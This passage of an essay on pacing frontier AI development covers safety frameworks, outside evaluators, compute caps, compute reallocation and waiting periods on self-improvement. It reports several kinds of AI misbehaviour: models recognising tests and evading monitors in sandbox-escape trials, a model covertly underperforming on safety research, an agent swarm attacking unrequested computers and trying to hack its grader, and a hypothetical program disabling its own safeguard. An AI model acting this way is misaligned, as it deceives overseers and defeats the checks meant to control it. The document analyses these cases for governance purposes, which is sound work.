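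The second sign would come too late in a fast explosion. In the growth model, the pace rises from fivefold to tenfold in only two months, when OpenAI would still be waiting for its several months of evidence. It would have to rely on recognising the superhuman researcher instead.

The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI employees, makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI has promised to halt since the framework's first version in December 2023, which let it develop a model further only if the risk left after safeguards was "high" or lower. In 2025 OpenAI added that it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase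 the overall risk. These conditions limit the exception, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

Google DeepMind never promised as much. The first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, in May 2024, said only that the company's response might include putting deployment or further development on hold. One threshold was a model that could make algorithms improve about three times as fast. By September 2025 the company had replaced this with two others. A model reaches the first if people have used it to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, and the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. The main responses are tighter security and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. An internal governance body must approve the safety case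 before deployment. Since September 2025 this requirement has also covered large-scale use inside Google, which matters because an intelligence explosion could happen without any public release.

### What the gauges measure

The oldest measure is a set of tasks typical of AI research, but it is becoming less useful. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, notes that Anthropic's best tests of this kind have saturated, meaning models score so close to the maximum that the tests can no longer separate strong models from stronger ones.

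A capability index gets around this by combining many benchmarks. In the method that Ho and colleagues published in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, every model has a capability *C*, every benchmark has a difficulty *D*, and the expected score is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates models. Take *a* = 1. A model whose capability is 3 above the difficulty of a benchmark scores 95%, and one that is 5 above scores 99%, so a large improvement hardly shows. On a benchmark that is 4 points harder, the same two models score 27% and 73%. Fitting the formula to all available scores at once puts models on a single scale even if nobody has given them the same tests.

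Anthropic's threshold concerns the slope of such a scale, which is harder to measure because each new model adds only one point and estimating a slope takes several. The policy also requires that the faster pace be plausibly linked to automation rather than to more staff or chips. This is why METR's investigators examined computing, staffing and employee surveys as well as test results, as Lorica reports.

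Surveys and activity records respond faster than benchmarks because they can change as soon as researchers change how they work. But staff misjudge how much they gain from AI, and Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development relied partly on Claude's own measurements. A company could reasonably use the fast measures as an early warning and the slow ones as confirmation, provided that it is required to act on the warning.

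### Who reads the gauges

For most of this period the companies took their own measurements and described the results. Anthropic's policy requires an outside reviewer only when a risk report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The Trust can ask for a review at other times, but Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report.

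METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, conducted in the same period, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. An outside reviewer can thus publish criticism of a company's risk assessment, but the criticism does not automatically trigger any action.

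Reviewers of this kind mostly see the evidence that a company gives them. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with roughly an employee's access, and can look for evidence the company didn't offer. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September 2026, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the access would be permanent. The evaluators had started work by the end of November. Permanent access could also remove much of the delay in measurement, because an evaluator who already knows the company's data doesn't need eleven weeks to begin answering a question.

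An evaluator may be given access to evidence that it can't publish. For its October assessment, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk but not the redacted evidence, and some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they hid. This can work if the evaluator can report to somebody with the power to act, but if the public is the only audience, people have to trust the evaluator almost as much as they previously had to trust the company.

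The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026, extends outside checks to other companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before they have standards to audit against. The companies choose their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's policy for its own reviews is stricter about selection. It excludes organisations that have a financial stake in the company or depend entirely on its business, and the Trust must approve the choice.

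Amodei wants a law that goes further. It would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and embedded evaluators at every frontier company. It would also let the government block a model that presents an unacceptable risk, so the decision to stop would no longer rest only with the developer.

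### Circuit breakers for groups of agents

All these policies test one model at a time. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, argues that this could miss the danger, because general intelligence may first appear in a network of AI agents that divide up work, even though no single agent has it. One agent might search for company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, while a fourth assigns the tasks. Such a network might reach a dangerous level of capability without anybody releasing a new model, for example because somebody introduced a better way to distribute tasks.

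Tomašev and colleagues propose confining AI agents to a market that has controlled connections to the outside world and three built-in layers of protection against runaway intelligence.

- Static controls are always on. Barriers divide the market into sections, so an agent that runs code can't directly call one that has access to data, and has to go through a slow, monitored gateway.
- Dynamic controls respond to measurements, such as one group's share of computing power, the rate at which an agent creates new agents, or a sudden rise in test scores. If a measurement passes its limit, the system can isolate the agents and ration their resources.
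- Emergency controls slow the interactions between agents or disable the riskiest tools, such as those for self-modification, across the market.

A related set of circuit breakers would start by raising transaction costs for a few hyperactive agents and escalate, if necessary, to pausing all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume only after an analysis of what went wrong.

This design is the closest to a household fuse, because the system that takes the measurement also cuts the power. It can act at machine speed, without waiting for people to meet as a company policy requires. It also suits a software explosion, in which millions of AI agents doing research might pass work to one another, because the rate at which agents create other agents can be measured hourly, unlike a benchmark trend.

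The proposal sets no numerical limits, though, and normal AI research might set off many of these tripwires. A company that starts a thousand new agents for an urgent experiment looks much like the start of a runaway. Tomašev and colleagues also recognise that each connection to the outside world makes the market more useful but less secure, and that a capable system could manipulate the people who check its actions or give them too much to check. The design works only on agents inside the market, and a company that runs the market for its own research could also raise the limits.

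### A ceiling on assessed risk

Capability is only a proxy for danger, because a very capable model with excellent safeguards may be safer than a weaker one with none. A government could therefore limit risk directly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* presents this as the last and most difficult of four options. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work over a given future period leads to an existential disaster. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates and require every company to keep its average below a ceiling.

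The attraction of these tripwires is that companies could choose how to comply. A company might switch to a less efficient type of model whose reasoning people can follow, or pay for closer monitoring. If it caught a model trying to shape its successor's goals, it would have a strong reason to withdraw that model, which is better than continuing to use it a little more slowly.

The AI Futures Project suggests an average risk of about 1% a month for each company, but doesn't show the arithmetic. In its example, three companies are at the frontier, and AI goes from fully automating coding to beating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 1.5 years and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Safety cases reduce the chance to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China.

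Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month has the same independent risk *h*, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *h*)^54. A total risk of 40% means that this chance is 0.6, so

*h* = 1 − 0.6^(1/54) ≈ 0.94%

which is roughly 1%. The same calculation for a total of 75% gives 2.5%, so the ceiling would remove more than 60% of each company's monthly risk.

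However, the transition takes 18 months at full speed, and the ceiling is supposed to slow it down. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. With an extra year, the transition takes 30 months, and a limit of 1% a month allows much more than 40% in total.

| Length of the transition | Monthly limit that keeps the total at 40% | Total risk if each company uses the full 1% |
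|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0.94% | 42% |
| 30 months | 0.57% | 60% |
| 5 years | 0.28% | 84% |

Slower work would presumably make most months safer than the limit requires. But a limit on monthly risk needs to be paired with a limit on total risk, or a company could comply every month while the risk accumulated. The group adds that the early months would probably be safer than the later ones, so the highest monthly limit would have to be above the average.

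Even a 1% risk is very high. The AI Futures Project points out that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Spread over the hours of a month, 1% is about 14,000 times that rate, for a much worse event. The group chose 1% as a level one country might achieve alone while its rival kept racing, but doesn't consider that risk acceptable in itself.

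The larger difficulty is that nobody can measure the risk. Aviation regulators have records of millions of flights, while no one has observed an AI takeover. If one assessor estimates 0.1% and another 5%, the simple average is about 2.6% and the company has to stop. If the first estimate is given five times the weight of the second, the average is about 0.9% and the company can continue. METR's pilot assessment gave no numerical estimates of risk.

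### The case against relying on safety cases now

By 30 November 2026, the AI Futures Project was arguing against a popular version of this approach, in which a company must convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if they aren't convinced. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) raises two main objections.

A company's work can be dangerous even if it never deploys a model, because somebody could steal its algorithms and use them to build a harmful one. A rule that permits full-speed development until a model is dangerous may also stop it too late. Rivals have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, but a company or country that sacrificed progress by slowing down now would show that it was serious.

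The second objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgement while companies pressed them to approve their models. Westover expects that companies would then continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". Vague standards could also let regulators favour one company over another. Westover also mentions the opposite error, a pause so long that an adversary takes the lead.

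The first objection mostly doesn't apply to the group's earlier proposal, in which assessors would judge everything a company does and could count the risk of theft. The second applies to both versions, and the group had already acknowledged it, warning that companies would put pressure on assessors and that a government could abuse subjective estimates. The urgency seems to be the main change. Westover thinks that security failures at AI companies and OpenAI's incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, already show that developing AI at full speed is unsafe. Westover also thinks governments shouldn't wait for a mature science of risk before they slow development, and proposes simple restrictions as stopgaps on which models and how much computing power companies may use for AI research.

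As the earlier proposal explained, these restrictions would gain most of their time at relatively low levels of capability. A slowdown is worth more later, when the risks are greater and the AI can help more with safety research. Even so, a rule that regulators can check and apply equally to everyone is a better starting point than an ideal rule that depends on science that doesn't exist yet, and the two can operate together while that science develops.

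In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Westover's colleague Eli Lifland supports Amodei's proposal that governments should be able to block dangerous models. Lifland expects these judgements to be contested however careful the procedure, but prefers them to letting companies weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

### When the model affects the measurement

An AI model may recognise a test and behave differently during it, in which case the result may reveal little about how the model behaves at work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its safety argument, the possibilities that models recognise tests more often than the company believes, have stronger hidden abilities, or change suddenly as they grow. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, although Claude is one of the systems being assessed. Such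 a review can turn up mistakes, but Anthropic's own policy warns that once AI does much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, people should consider whether the AI has manipulated the evidence.

One way to notice such behaviour is to read the reasoning a model writes as it works. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that this method is becoming less reliable. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute found that no other method can yet fully replace reading visible reasoning. A tripwire that depends on this method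 may therefore become less sensitive as models become more dangerous.

A model can also perform below its ability, which is the most direct way to defeat a limit on capability. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Astra model matched coding tasks with different stated purposes. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the work appeared to be research on AI capabilities, but about 10% when it appeared to be safety research. It didn't disclose that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The lower scores were associated with ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thinks openly refusing would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as training models to evade monitors.

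A gap of this size would matter in a tripwire test, which is itself a kind of safety work, because a fuse with its limit at 15% would trip at the higher score but not at the lower one. The study wasn't about tripwires, though, and it doesn't show that models deliberately fail capability tests.

Testers could compare results under different descriptions, as OpenAI did, or lower the limit to allow for the gap. Neither is certain to work on the next model. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, so a correction based on it would have been zero. The gap in GPT-6 Astra grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

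## Limits on computing power

One reason to limit AI through computing power, or compute, is that a model can't change how many arithmetic operations its developer used to train it, whereas it can deliberately underperform on a test. A limit can apply to a single training run, to all the compute a company uses for AI research, or to the total supply of chips. If only training runs are capped, a company could comply while devoting more and more chips to research.

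### Why chips are easier to control than software

Anyone can copy a program across a border at almost no cost, but advanced chips are expensive and very hard to make. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) points out that only one company, ASML, makes the machines that etch them. TSMC manufactures most of the chips, and a few firms such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design them. A government that wanted to track the chips would need the cooperation of only a handful of companies.

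Compute is also unusually easy to measure. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues note in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that developers can estimate the compute for a training run before it starts and that others can verify it afterwards. A capability test can only be run once a model exists. Because frontier training costs millions of dollars, a threshold near the frontier does not affect universities and small companies.

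Limits can also be built into the chips themselves. Aguirre describes chips that would connect only to approved chips, or that would stop after a licensed number of operations until a regulator renewed the licence. The second design would work much like a household fuse. A regulator could check a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded message. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within a millisecond, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Aguirre thinks existing chips could support a first version of these controls, but that resisting determined tampering would require new hardware.

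### Aguirre's hard caps

Aguirre, a physicist and cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, wants governments to ban training runs above 10^27 operations and AI systems that run at more than 10^20 operations a second. He intends the training cap to limit how powerful AI becomes and the running cap to limit how fast it works.

The United States would begin by asking companies to stop any training run that might exceed the cap. Within about a year, companies would have to register runs above 10^25 operations, and any cluster of chips capable of 10^18 operations a second would need regular permission from a remote controller. At full speed, such a cluster would take about four months to reach the registration threshold and 32 years to reach the cap, so a regulator would have plenty of time to notice it. An international agency would later set the caps, lowering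 them as algorithms improved or raising them if developers could show that this was safe.

The count would include all the computation that contributed to a model, such as generating its training data and training any larger model whose outputs it learned from. Otherwise a company could train an enormous model, use it to teach a small one, and report only the small one. But Aguirre doesn't count discarded trial models, so a company could run any number of large experiments as long as no single model went over the cap.

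The running cap wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion either. If each token takes about 10^12 operations, which is plausible for a large model, the 20 million AI researchers in Chan and colleagues' estimate would need only 1.2 × 10^20 operations a second. A single system just under Aguirre's cap could do the work of about 17 million of them. His caps might delay the most powerful machines, but AI self-improvement could still speed up considerably.

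### Legal thresholds

Existing laws set lower thresholds, but a developer that exceeds them doesn't have to stop. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations have extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

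President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set the first compute threshold, also 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, for models that exceeded the same threshold and cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it.

Pistillo and colleagues recommend using a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, because compute is only a rough guide to danger. A filter can be set low, since the developer of a harmless model loses only the time it takes to comply. A hard cap at the same level would stop that model altogether, so there is pressure to set a cap much higher, which makes it more likely that a dangerous model will fall below it.

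### How better algorithms erode a cap

A cap on operations becomes weaker as algorithms improve, because developers can do more with the same number of operations. Suppose a capability takes *N* operations today, the cap is *C*, and efficiency improves by a factor of *k* each year. The capability fits under the cap after

*t* = ln(*N*/*C*)/ln(*k*)

years. With the sixfold yearly improvement used earlier for the self-improvement loop, a capability that needs 10^28 operations today fits under a cap of 10^26 in ln(100)/ln(6), or about 2.6 years.

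The result depends on *k*, which is uncertain. Aguirre cites a rate of 2.5 from image recognition and concedes that at this rate a fixed limit on the most capable AI would not be useful for very long. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate 3.5 from the growing length of tasks AI can complete, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Time until a 10^28 capability fits under 10^26 |
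|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 5.0 years |
| 3.5 times | 3.7 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years |
| 6 times at first, accelerating as in the growth model with *r* = 1.5 | 1.3 years |

The last row is the most worrying because it describes an intelligence explosion, which is what the cap is supposed to prevent.

Some improvements, like the transformer, help mainly in large runs, so a cap would erode more slowly than the formula implies. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency by 10% in a small run but fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. On the other hand, the formula leaves out improvements that need little training, such as better tools.

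A regulator could keep up by lowering the cap sixfold every year, but the limit would soon apply to ordinary equipment. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 32,000 chips can complete a run of 10^26 operations in three months. After three years of sixfold cuts, about 150 chips could reach the cap in the same time. Finding every room with 150 chips is much harder for inspectors than finding a data centre with 32,000.

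### Frontier models below 10^26

In December 2026 Anthropic provided evidence that this erosion is well advanced. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Neither a hard cap at California's threshold nor Aguirre's cap, which is ten times higher, would have stopped any of these models.

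Another Anthropic cofounder, Sam McCandlish, said that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone would miss some capable models, and that relying on it had left the incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. He also said that outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's training compute, which is a reason to rely on records that developers are required to keep rather than on outside estimates.

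The disclosure casts doubt on agreements that depend on finding every large cluster. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that projects too small for anyone to monitor may already be able to train dangerous models. But the word "most" in the disclosure allows for exceptions. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov suggests that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10^26, and guesses that a model as capable as Fable 5.0 would take about that much even with the latest methods. If so, a cap could still briefly delay the most capable models.

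One response is to limit a quantity that reflects both compute and algorithms. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies base common limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that a member of METR's staff considered this much better than compute alone because so much of the progress comes from efficiency. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore make a model much better at AI research without changing its pretraining loss.

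### Dividing a company's compute

Another option is to limit the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. The AI Futures Project suggests that the US government require frontier companies to devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research whose results they publish. This would leave at most 5% for everything that improves capability, including experiments, training and running AI researchers. Raising the customer share to 100% would pause work on capability.

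Better algorithms don't make such a rule easier to evade, because it limits effort rather than model size. Companies could also keep earning money from their existing models, which should make them less hostile to the rule than to a shutdown.

The requirement to publish removes the need to decide exactly what counts as safety research, which would be hard because much research improves both safety and capability. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would pay the whole cost and give the results to its competitors. But having to publish everything would also discourage it from testing safety on its best models, since the results could reveal how they work. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow some exceptions and start with a share of about 5%, raising it to 25% once the arrangement worked.

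Embedded auditors would check how the company used its chips. It could still try to evade the rule in several ways.

- It could sell computing to a friendly firm that generated training data and sold the data back. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying data generated by AI.
- It could train its next model on records of what customers did, so that serving customers became a form of research. The proposal would ban this too.
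- It could generate large amounts of training data before the rule took effect.
- It could use people to find ways to run its models more cheaply, which takes little compute.

A limit set as a percentage of compute also weakens as a company buys more chips. If a company cut the share it spends on capability research from 64% to 15%, that research would have about a quarter of its previous compute. But if the company's total compute doubled every year, the research would have nearly as much compute after two years as it had before the cut.

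### Checking the figures

In November two of the group's researchers published a more detailed plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). It would start with regular, audited reports of how companies use their compute. Companies would then shift compute away from capability research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic had already suggested publishing figures on compute use.

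In the full version by Dean and Larsen (2026), a company would log each computing job with its owner, chip type, hours used and data involved. AI classifiers and people would sort the jobs into categories, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it had classified as unrelated to capability. Larger projects would be more likely to be sampled, so hiding a large research programme under a harmless label would be risky.

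Dean and Larsen think this basic system would fail under the pressure of a real slowdown, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with a 15% limit could use 21%. Under the earlier rule, which leaves only 5%, the same error would more than double the research a company could do.

Some of the error comes from deciding what counts as capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026) note in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that counting everything a company does as capability research would be simple and very hard to cheat, but would leave the company no compute for safety work or customers. They therefore allow exceptions but count doubtful cases as capability research. This will penalise some harmless work, but exempting doubtful cases would encourage companies to relabel capability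 research as something else.

The same records would help enforce other kinds of limits. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that almost any restriction on research needs them, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

### How much a cut would slow progress

Simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model suggest that a company whose research compute was cut to a tenth would take about six times as long to get from one level of capability to another (80% interval 3.5 to 8 times). With a sixfold slowdown, a transition that would otherwise take a year and a half would take nine years.

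Progress initially becomes ten times slower, since the company has a tenth as much compute for training. The pace then partly recovers, because the company keeps its existing models and better software gets more out of the remaining chips. Let *f* be the factor by which the cut reduces research effort, and let β again describe how fast ideas get harder to find. The long-run slowdown is approximately

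(*f* × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

If *f* is 4 and β is 1, the slowdown is the square root of 40, or about 6.3. It is larger than *f* because the company has to make up for its missing chips with better software, and by then the easy improvements are gone.

The baseline is a company whose compute stays at its original level, not one that keeps buying chips. The model also assumes that the company cuts compute for experiments, AI researchers and training in the same proportion, and that it never has to train a new model from scratch, which would make the slowdown greater. The figure for how much research depends on experiments comes from a poll of people who do AI research, so the result is only as reliable as their guesses.

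Larsen and Dean's own forecast is much more modest. They estimate that a 15% limit on capability research from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year, which they think is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover. Their limit is a smaller cut, and companies would presumably keep adding chips. Larsen and Dean want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

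Whitfill and colleagues studied a milder change, in which compute keeps growing but more slowly. They measured progress by METR's time horizon, which is how long a human would need for the software tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew at a steady rate. In their model, the two growth rates are proportional, so halving one halves the other. Using OpenAI's spending forecasts, which imply slower compute growth from about 2028, they predicted that AI would reach one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, they predicted a delay of seven years.

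The proportionality comes largely from assuming that better algorithms depend only on compute for experiments, not on the number of researchers. This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute still reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, but they did not add millions of AI researchers. They also checked one of the model's predictions on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained with similar methods at several sizes. The time horizon rose fairly steadily with training compute, but the curve flattened somewhat at the top. This supports the link between compute and performance but doesn't test whether AI researchers could replace experiments.

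Anthropic's recent acceleration is some evidence on that question. METR attributed most of it to AI, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with more productive researchers has a strong incentive to give them more chips, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share to less than half. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

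labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With labour unchanged, a tenfold cut in compute for experiments would make software progress 2.8 times slower. If AI did all the research and the compute used to run it also fell tenfold, progress would be ten times slower. A limit on research compute would therefore slow progress more as AI took over the work, unlike a cap on training runs, which becomes less effective as algorithms improve.

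### When a cap leads to a jump

The usual objection to caps is that they create an overhang of unused chips, which companies could put to work all at once when the caps end.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* shows that such a jump can happen only if the cap ends suddenly or somebody evades it, and only if developers can then catch up with where they would have been without it. If the cap lasts and nobody can evade it, there is no jump, however many chips accumulate.

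Suppose a cap on training runs lasts two years. Each year, the chips available for a large run quadruple and algorithms become six times as efficient. Companies can use the better algorithms under the cap, so only unused chips build up. When the cap ends, the next run can be 16 times larger. Chips and algorithms together would normally improve training 24-fold in a year, so a 16-fold jump is about ten months of progress at once. That jump is dangerous, but it is much less than the two years the cap lasted.

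Catching up might also be difficult. AI Impacts points out that a run of 10^28 operations would go better if the company had done one of 10^27 the year before. Weaker models also earn less money and attract less investment, so companies might have bought fewer chips. Nobody knows how much these effects matter, because there is no good historical example of a technology that governments held back in this way and then released.

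The government can reduce the danger by raising the cap gradually. If it doubled the cap every three months, the same 16-fold increase would take a year, with time to test each new model and stop if necessary. An expiry date increases the danger because companies can prepare for it.

A rule on how companies divide their compute could create a larger overhang. Companies could switch the chips that serve customers to research almost at once, because those chips are already running. A company that raised research from 5% of its compute back to 64% would have nearly 13 times as much research compute. The AI Futures Project calls such unused capacity "dry tinder" and warns it could cause a very fast takeoff if a long international agreement collapsed.

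A limit on total supply avoids most of this because the extra chips don't exist, and building the factories to make them takes years. But it would also deprive hospitals, schools and everyone else of computing they could use safely. A country that limited only its own supply would also give up an advantage. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China and argues that this is its main advantage, more than a few months' lead in research. That makes a limit on supply hard to adopt without an agreement between the two countries.

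Caps on training runs have a similar effect among companies. AI Impacts notes that such a cap uses up the leading company's head start, since its rivals can keep improving until they reach the cap too. When the cap ended, several companies might be competing from the same position, and none could slow down without falling behind.

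## Waiting periods and other speed limits on self-improvement

A waiting period limits how soon a company may use a new model to help build the next one. The company can otherwise use its chips as it likes, whereas a compute cap limits how much computing power it can put into improving AI.

### Yudkowsky's controlled ascent

The idea of slowing an AI's self-improvement goes back at least to Yudkowsky (2001). In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he worried about a "hard takeoff", a sudden intelligence explosion inside a single self-improving program. The timing of a possible takeoff depends on computing power and the program's skill at rewriting its own code, not on the programmers' progress in making it friendly to people. He argued that if a takeoff becomes possible before the programmers are ready, they should ask the program to wait while they catch up. He called this delay a "controlled ascent",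 or "Slow down and ask for directions".

Limiting the speed of self-improvement takes very little code in a primitive AI. Yudkowsky imagined a program that makes about 1,000 improvements to itself on a normal day, such as finding a new rule of thumb or successfully adjusting a setting. In the fullest version of his design, a counter adds up the improvements that no programmer has yet approved.

- At 10,000, the program sends the programmers an early warning.
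- At 50,000, it stops trying to improve itself but stays awake.
- At 51,000, it saves its state and shuts down.

Programmers who approve the changes at the end of each day would never trip the counter. They could let the program make 10,000 improvements an hour, as long as they kept watching and approving. The counter therefore limits how far the program can get ahead of the people checking it, not how fast it improves. It has all four parts of a fuse, and the programmers reset it by approving the changes.

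Yudkowsky listed the counter's weaknesses. It counts improvements but ignores their size, so it would miss a takeoff made up of a few very large ones. The program might delete the counter, mistaking it for a bug. A more mature program would notice that something had switched off its self-improvement, and might undo the delay unless it accepted the reason for it. He doubted that anyone could justify to such a program a permanent delay, or a series of delays that it attributed to loss of nerve. He wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" during a controlled ascent and called the counter "only a makeshift safeguard", but he recommended it for every self-improving system.

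In 2026, the self-improvement loop runs through whole companies, with thousands of people and many copies of each model, so no single program can count the improvements. But a company can put the waiting period between one model and the next, because people control that step and can impose a delay without the AI's agreement.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. Amodei had thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively. Extra time would therefore have taught researchers little about models that could. He compared studying those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

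Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The second was the incident involving Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the system that was grading it. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

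He thought that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it making AI safe. That figure is useful for judging what he proposed next. His comparison with bacteria is another reason to slow down late in development, when there are capable models to study.

### Sixty days by law, fourteen by choice

Amodei's second essay, in November, outlined a law. Companies already use AI for routine jobs such as writing code that filters training data, and he doesn't object to that. But he thinks it would be dangerous to let models build their successors, which then build theirs, without any human intervention or understanding. To separate the two, he suggested that for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, companies should not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future models. An agency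 could lengthen the period substantially.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes his description of the wait as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Nuclear reactor operators push control rods in to slow the chain reaction and pull them out to let it speed up. The control rod comparison suits a safeguard meant to control speed, since a fuse can only break the circuit.

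Anthropic is trying a shorter wait: for the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that safety and security work is exempt. Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The current wait is at most a quarter of the one he wants the law to require.

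Anthropic has also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement. The delay runs from November to January and will last at least six weeks, mainly to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that OpenAI had echoed the call for guardrails, which is a much smaller step than adopting the same delays.

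### How a wait slows the loop

Suppose a company trains six models in a row. The first takes 90 days, and each later model takes 30% less time than the one before because better AI is doing the research. Suppose also that all work stops for a fixed period after each model.

| Model | Days without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 104 | 165 |
| 2 | 63 | 77 | 138 |
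| 3 | 44 | 58 | 119 |
| 4 | 31 | 45 | 106 |
| 5 | 22 | 36 | 97 |
| 6 | 15 | 29 | 90 |
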